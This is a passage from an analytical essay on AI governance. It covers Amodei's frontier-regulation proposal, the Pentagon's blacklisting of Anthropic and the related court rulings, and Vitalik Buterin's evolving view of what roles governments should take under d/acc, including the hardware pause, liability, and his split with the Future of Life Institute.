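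David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs while businesses with many small custom models could not, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Simple arithmetic gives his argument some support, since a compliance bill of $10 million a year is 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but half for one with $20 million.

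But Amodei's plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier. It would exempt the small firms Sacks had in mind as long as regulators set that threshold well and updated it as technology changed. Buterin's complaint about SB 1047 applies here too, since a poorly set threshold could catch small firms or miss a cheap new model that is just as dangerous. Sacks also has to explain who would stop a careless company. He told CBS in September that ensuring safety was up to developers and that fear of AI was becoming "a panic", according to *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

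Some people who favor regulation are suspicious for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed limit on AI development would make it harder for rivals to catch up. Karpf wants to entrust less power to Amodei, not leave AI unregulated. That requires capable public bodies, since legislators without their own experts would have to let the companies write the details of the rules.

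Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, no law had followed. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and plan to make AI a priority, but Trump could veto a bill. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that a bipartisan majority large enough to override a veto was possible but not likely.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

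Even a government with the expertise to oversee AI might use its authority for purposes other than oversight. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best recent test of that fear. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

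After Anthropic and the government failed to agree, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company in February 2026 of endangering national security. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk. Trump also ordered a government-wide ban on the company, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing business with it. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in sales.

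The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order, as Reuters reports in *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

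An appeals court decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so it would not perform national security tasks. He also warned that overly constrained models could shut down during military operations.

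The majority has a point, because an army needs to know that its equipment will work, and voters never chose Anthropic to decide how the country fights. But the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from another supplier. Instead, it chose a penalty that also affected Anthropic's dealings with other companies. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, was using the company's most powerful model. That makes it harder to believe that the software was too risky to use.

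The case gives d/acc's supporters strong evidence that officials will use whatever power they have to get what they want from an AI company. It is weaker evidence against safety regulation. The Pentagon acted as a customer and relied on existing procurement and security laws, so refusing to create an AI regulator would not have protected Anthropic. Judge Lin's ruling partly protected the company, and checks of this kind separate infrastructural power from despotic power.

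Amodei's proposal would still give the government more leverage. Anthropic lost customers because of the designation, but it could lose its place in the industry if ordered to stop training. An official could hint that approval would come sooner if a company dropped its limits on surveillance. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make such a threat riskier, but the courts took months to rule on the designations, and US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Congress could require a judge to review any blocking order within days. It could also give the technical decision to experts whom the White House can't easily dismiss, though the current arrangement at CAISSI is a poor model for that.

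The case also makes a hardware pause look less likely. Katsas worried that a supplier's safety limits might shut down AI in the middle of an operation. Buterin's lock would let a single international body deliberately shut down every army's AI at once. A government that blacklisted a company for restricting two uses of its software is unlikely to let three foreign or international organizations decide each week whether its military computers may run.

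## The role for governments that d/acc has come to accept

The hardware pause is the most drastic government power that Buterin has endorsed, and it is in tension with a philosophy built on distrust of central authority. But he always saw some role for governments, and between 2023 and 2026 he expanded it, mainly in paying for research and setting rules. He has said much less about governments buying goods in bulk or employing people to deliver them.

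### Smog, ozone and solar panels

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin used cleaner air as evidence that people can fix the problems technology causes. He cited London's recovery from the Great Smog of 1952, and recalled that the heavy smog he saw in China in 2014 had largely cleared by 2020. He stressed that this took deliberate effort, and much of that effort came from governments. Britain's Clean Air Act of 1956 let local councils restrict smoky fuel, and householders could reclaim most of the cost of converting their fireplaces. China's government ordered many factories and homes to stop burning coal, and fine-particle pollution in Beijing fell by more than half between 2013 and 2020. The Chinese government also used the kind of compulsion Buterin dislikes. In the winter of 2017, some villagers in northern China had no heating because officials had removed their coal stoves before the gas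 supply was ready.

Governments carried out the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty that he also praised, by banning companies from making certain chemicals and restricting trade with countries that had not joined. Admiring the treaty therefore means accepting regulation with penalties.

Buterin credited companies and governments with funding solar research, but panels also needed customers to become cheap. A German law of 2000 required grid companies to buy solar power at a high fixed price for 20 years, and households paid for it through their electricity bills. Demand from Germany and countries with similar laws gave Chinese manufacturers a reason to build huge factories, which made panels much cheaper. Buterin's favorite example of public research was therefore also a success for guaranteed purchasing, which he did not mention.

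He still put governments second to public discussion and culture, which in his telling shape what governments, scientists, philanthropists and businesses do. He was wary of the largest role anyone had proposed for governments, a multinational consortium to build superintelligent AI, because the consortium could easily become a small world government.

### Expertise before rules

In 2024 Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours said he could not think of an AI safety policy that would satisfy people who trust no authority. Buterin pointed to Britain, where he had just met officials working on AI. The government was regulating AI very little but was learning to test models so that it could act intelligently when it had to.

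The argument for this approach is that responding to AI too late might be fatal, but responding too early also does harm. A government that cracks down before the danger is obvious will, in Buterin's words, have "convinced a whole bunch of people to hate you" and may find it harder to act later. One that spends the time hiring experts can still choose how to respond. He saw a weakness in this approach, because nobody knows whether there will be a clear warning before AI becomes dangerous. Winter and Bullock made much the same case for preparation two years later, though they wanted far more money spent on it.

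Buterin also said AI rules would be tolerable if they exempted anything that runs on ordinary consumer hardware and gave hobbyists a simple way to know, without hiring a lawyer, that they were complying. He thought people would accept strong powers if a bright line limited their use, as with nuclear weapons. Countries had built what he called "pretty intrusive infrastructure" to control those weapons and had used it only for that purpose. He admitted that AI has no obvious equivalent of that bright line.

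He worries that a body without such a line would not stop at AI. A company that builds something just short of a deadly superintelligence could earn trillions of dollars, so an authority able to stop such a company would need enormous power. Once that authority existed, many different factions would try to seize it, and some would use it against technologies he favors, such as genetic engineering to make people more intelligent.

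The exemption for consumer hardware is sensible today, but the case for it would weaken with time. If Buterin is right that laptops catch up with supercomputers in about five years, an exemption written in 2024 would by 2029 cover models as capable as the largest of 2024. A government that wanted to restrict those models would then have to break its promise to hobbyists.

*d/acc* added liability and the hardware pause in January 2025. Buterin still warned against putting liability everywhere, because small inventors benefit from not having to fear lawsuits. He granted that holding technology back sometimes works, as with nuclear non-proliferation and Europe's healthier food, but he thought such restraint could not last forever. He also objected to central planning, arguing that it hands control to elites who may abuse it and that plans made for the present go out of date.

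In the same essay, Buterin placed d/acc in a liberal tradition that includes John Stuart Mill, whose emphasis on education he admired. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill wanted the state to require that every child be educated and to help poor parents with the fees. But he did not want it to run most schools, because he feared it would mold everyone alike. Buterin is similarly comfortable with the state paying for services and setting requirements but uneasy about it delivering them, though he likes compulsion less than Mill did.

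### A game, not a player

Buterin generalized this view in his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*. He wrote that a government should be "like a game", not a player. The rules of a game let people with different aims compete and cooperate, while a player has its own aims and tries to win. In this sense, a court that enforces contracts is part of the game, and a ruler who directs the whole economy toward national glory is a player.

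He allowed an exception for emergencies, provided the extra power is tightly limited. For centuries, the Roman republic handled crises by appointing a dictator who was supposed to step down within six months. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar made himself dictator for life in 44 BC. Such limits can evidently last a long time, but they depend on other people being able to enforce them against someone with an army.

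Buterin also asked governments to make technology spread, which is quite ambitious. He worried that companies with a lead would use it to get further ahead, and suggested three remedies: rules requiring products to work with rivals' products, a ban on non-compete agreements (contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor), and a tax on proprietary products. All three fit his metaphor, since they change the rules so that nobody wins permanently. They differ greatly in how much they require of the state.

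A ban on non-competes is the easiest to administer. California has refused to enforce most such agreements since 1872, and its judges need no special expertise to do so. A national ban has been harder to establish. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted one in 2024 that would have covered about 30 million workers, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down before it took effect, ruling that the agency lacked the authority to issue it. The commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

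Interoperability rules take more skill. The European Union made USB-C the common charging port for new phones at the end of 2024, and officials can check compliance by looking at the phone. Software is much harder to inspect. In March 2025 the European Commission issued detailed instructions on how Apple should open the iPhone to other companies' watches and headphones, and Apple challenged them in court. To write such instructions, officials have to understand an operating system nearly as well as the company's own engineers do.

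The tax would probably be the hardest to design. Suppose a company sells $1 billion worth of air testers a year, and keeping the design secret earns it an extra $200 million. A 10% tax on sales would cost it $100 million, so it would pay the tax and keep the secret. A 25% tax would cost it $250 million, so it would do better to publish. But a tax high enough to make the company publish also reduces the reward for inventing the next design. Someone also has to decide how much a company must publish to avoid the tax, for instance whether it is enough to release its code but not the data it used.

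Policies that spread technology can also conflict with defense. An early copy of a model that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, which is why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Good defenses may solve this in the long run, but they should be ready before a law forces dangerous tools into the open. Governments would therefore need to decide which technologies to exempt, which goes beyond enforcing neutral rules.

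### The break with the Future of Life Institute

The 2021 memecoin windfall that paid for CryptoRelief also funded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks and best known for its 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. Buterin expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for its tokens, but it got about $500 million, according to TodayOnChain. On March 13, 2026, he distanced himself from FLI on X, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*.

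He complained that FLI had moved from a broad technical plan for reducing existential risks to cultural and political campaigning. He feared that coordinated political action with so much money behind it could have "authoritarian and fragile" results. He also thought FLI was relying on weak protections. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* reports that he criticized proposals to build safeguards into AI models and into the tools that make biological material.

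A test published in 2024 supports his view of those safeguards. Companies that make DNA to order often check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, but when researchers at MIT used simple disguises to order fragments of the 1918 flu virus, 36 of 38 companies sent them. Someone who favors regulation could conclude instead that governments should require better checks and test companies regularly. According to MEXC, Buterin fears that political enforcement of biosafety limits could end in a ban on open-source AI. The fear is reasonable, because people can strip the safeguards from an open model, and a government that depends on those safeguards will be tempted to forbid such models.

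Still, legislatures rarely pass liability laws or join treaties unless somebody campaigns for them, so Buterin needs politics too if he wants governments to adopt his proposals. His objection makes most sense as one about scale, since a private group with half a billion dollars and a single program can itself become a center of power. He did not reject FLI altogether, and supported some of its recent moves. The dispute also exposed a weakness in private funding, because when FLI adopted a different purpose from the one Buterin had given the money for, he could do little except complain in public.

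### The debate with Guillaume Verdon

Less than two weeks later, Buterin was the one arguing for more restraint, in a podcast debate with Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the chip company Extropic, who promotes effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos. The podcast came out on March 25, according to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). Verdon argued for pushing progress as fast as possible, while Buterin wanted more care to avoid both concentrated power and a loss of control over AI. They also discussed whether slowing AI down was realistic or desirable.

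Around the same time, Coinlive reported that Buterin thought human-level AI would be safer in eight years than in four. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile but a 400-year delay was unacceptable. A rough calculation shows why someone might think so. About 62 million people die each year. Even if AI could end all deaths on the day it arrived, a four-year delay would lead to about 250 million deaths, equal to 3% of the people alive today. The delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the risk of human extinction by three percentage points, and in 2024 Buterin had put the risk of an outcome that bad at 8% or 9%. At the same rate, a 400-year delay would lead to about 25 billion deaths.

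But he doubted that humanity could choose the eight-year path. Only governments acting together could enforce it, so his doubt is about whether they have the capacity and the will. He has also kept looking for ways to avoid relying on them. TraeAI's *Vitalik Buterin谈人工智能时代的人类自主性*, a Chinese summary of another podcast interview, describes his interest in "sanctuary technology", systems that keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom.

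### Which jobs he accepts

| Job | Buterin's position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | Accepted | Solar research (2023); up to $5 billion for defenses such as clean air (2024) |
| Buy | Not addressed as a policy | He called the COVID-19 vaccine programs a huge success (2024) |
| Provide | Accepted for testing AI, otherwise barely addressed | Britain's in-house experts (2024) |
| Regulate | Accepted with conditions | Montreal Protocol (2023); liability (January 2025); rules to spread technology (December 2025) |
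| Compel companies and hardware owners | Accepted with conditions | A temporary pause that treats everyone alike (January 2025) |
| Compel individuals | Refused, apart from ordinary taxes | Objections to vaccine mandates and coercive distancing (2023 and 2025) |

The refusal in the last row may not be absolute. When he described to 80,000 Hours a united response to a plague that kills 45% of its victims, he included agreeing to "close everything down". He seems to object less to closing things than to forcing closure on a divided public. That leaves open what a government should do about the minority who would refuse even during such a plague.

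One gap is who would buy defenses on a large scale. In the same interview, Buterin imagined a vaccine printer in essentially every village. India alone has about 640,000 villages. If a printer cost $10,000, equipping them would take $6.4 billion, more than the $5 billion he mentioned for defenses of many kinds. Few villages would spend $10,000 on a machine they might need once in ten years, so the plan depends on a large buyer that he does not name.

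His metaphor may explain the omission. A government that decides which vaccines to back and orders 100 million doses of each is a player. But governments can also buy in a way that resembles a game. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. Any company whose vaccine met the published standard could compete for the money, so officials did not have to pick a winner in advance. Buterin could endorse this kind of buying without changing his principles. It suits emergencies less well, because governments then do better to pay for factories directly, and so have to choose among them.

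The lack of direct public provision in d/acc is a smaller gap than it first appears. Private contractors built London's sewers and private companies made most of the COVID-19 vaccines that Western countries used, so a government can often get the result without building or manufacturing anything itself. Buterin has also left room for democratic communities to install clean-air systems. He mostly leaves out the staff governments would need, such as engineers for interoperability rules, assessors for a tax on proprietary products, and inspectors for a hardware pause. He praised Britain for hiring technical staff to test AI but has not called for them elsewhere, though small water utilities and rural hospitals lack them just as badly.

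### Advocates who like the state more

Entrepreneur First, the London incubator that funds defensive startups, calls its program "def/acc", a name that keeps the reference to defense but drops decentralization. Matt Clifford, who co-founded the incubator, called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world. He had helped lead the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held in 2023.

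His government work covers several of the jobs that Buterin neglects. In 2022 he became chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body with £800 million to spend on risky research. One of its programs put £59 million toward AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. The program's leader, David Dalrymple, had earlier proposed the Open Agency Architecture, a plan for splitting an AI system into separate parts with people giving feedback between them. The state thus hired and funded a thinker whose plan Buterin had praised in his 2023 essay.

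Clifford also wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the British government published in January 2025. It recommended that the state expand its own computing capacity for research twentyfold by 2030, and that public services pilot AI products and buy the successful ones at scale. The government would therefore be both a provider of computing power and a customer for AI products. But the plan was mainly about economic growth, so it shows how someone sympathetic to defensive technology would use the state rather than what a def/acc government would look like.

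Clifford's career is also an example of the closeness between companies and the state that Buterin fears. Clifford held investments in technology firms while advising the government on AI, and critics complained of a conflict of interest. A state that wants people who understand a new industry will often have to recruit them from it, as Britain did when it chose Kate Bingham to work on its vaccines. Disclosure rules help, but someone independent has to enforce them.

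In 2025 the American researchers Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry proposed a version with a narrower task. It would be a large project that uses AI to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common security flaws. Their proposal appeared in a collection from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that urges the federal government to take up such work. The finished code would be open to everyone, so nobody would have to trust the government that helped pay for it. This comes close to reconciling d/acc with a capable state, at least for software.

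### Concessions, or there from the start?

Much of what looks like a concession was already in Buterin's 2023 essay, including support for public research and a binding treaty. Even his 2025 call for governments to make technology spread extended his earlier suggestion of mandatory open source for AI models. Critics are therefore wrong to describe him as a libertarian who has only gradually accepted a role for the state.

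In January 2025, by contrast, he proposed liability and the hardware pause for AI in reply to critics of his first essay. These were genuine concessions, and he made them openly.

Buterin has also changed his view, less visibly, of when governments should step in. In 2023 he presented intervention mainly as something to accept where culture failed. By the end of 2025 he was asking states to act routinely against concentrated technology, without waiting to see whether social pressure would work. The amount of effort that social pressure took within Ethereum may have contributed to this change.

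He still distrusts anyone who wants to win. In November 2026 he opposed letting the most careful AI companies race ahead and pause later, for much the same reason that he opposes letting one country do so. If neither a company nor a country may take the lead, the remaining way to slow AI down is an agreement among rival governments, all of which would have to admit the same inspectors. Such an agreement would require far more of states than anything in his first essay.
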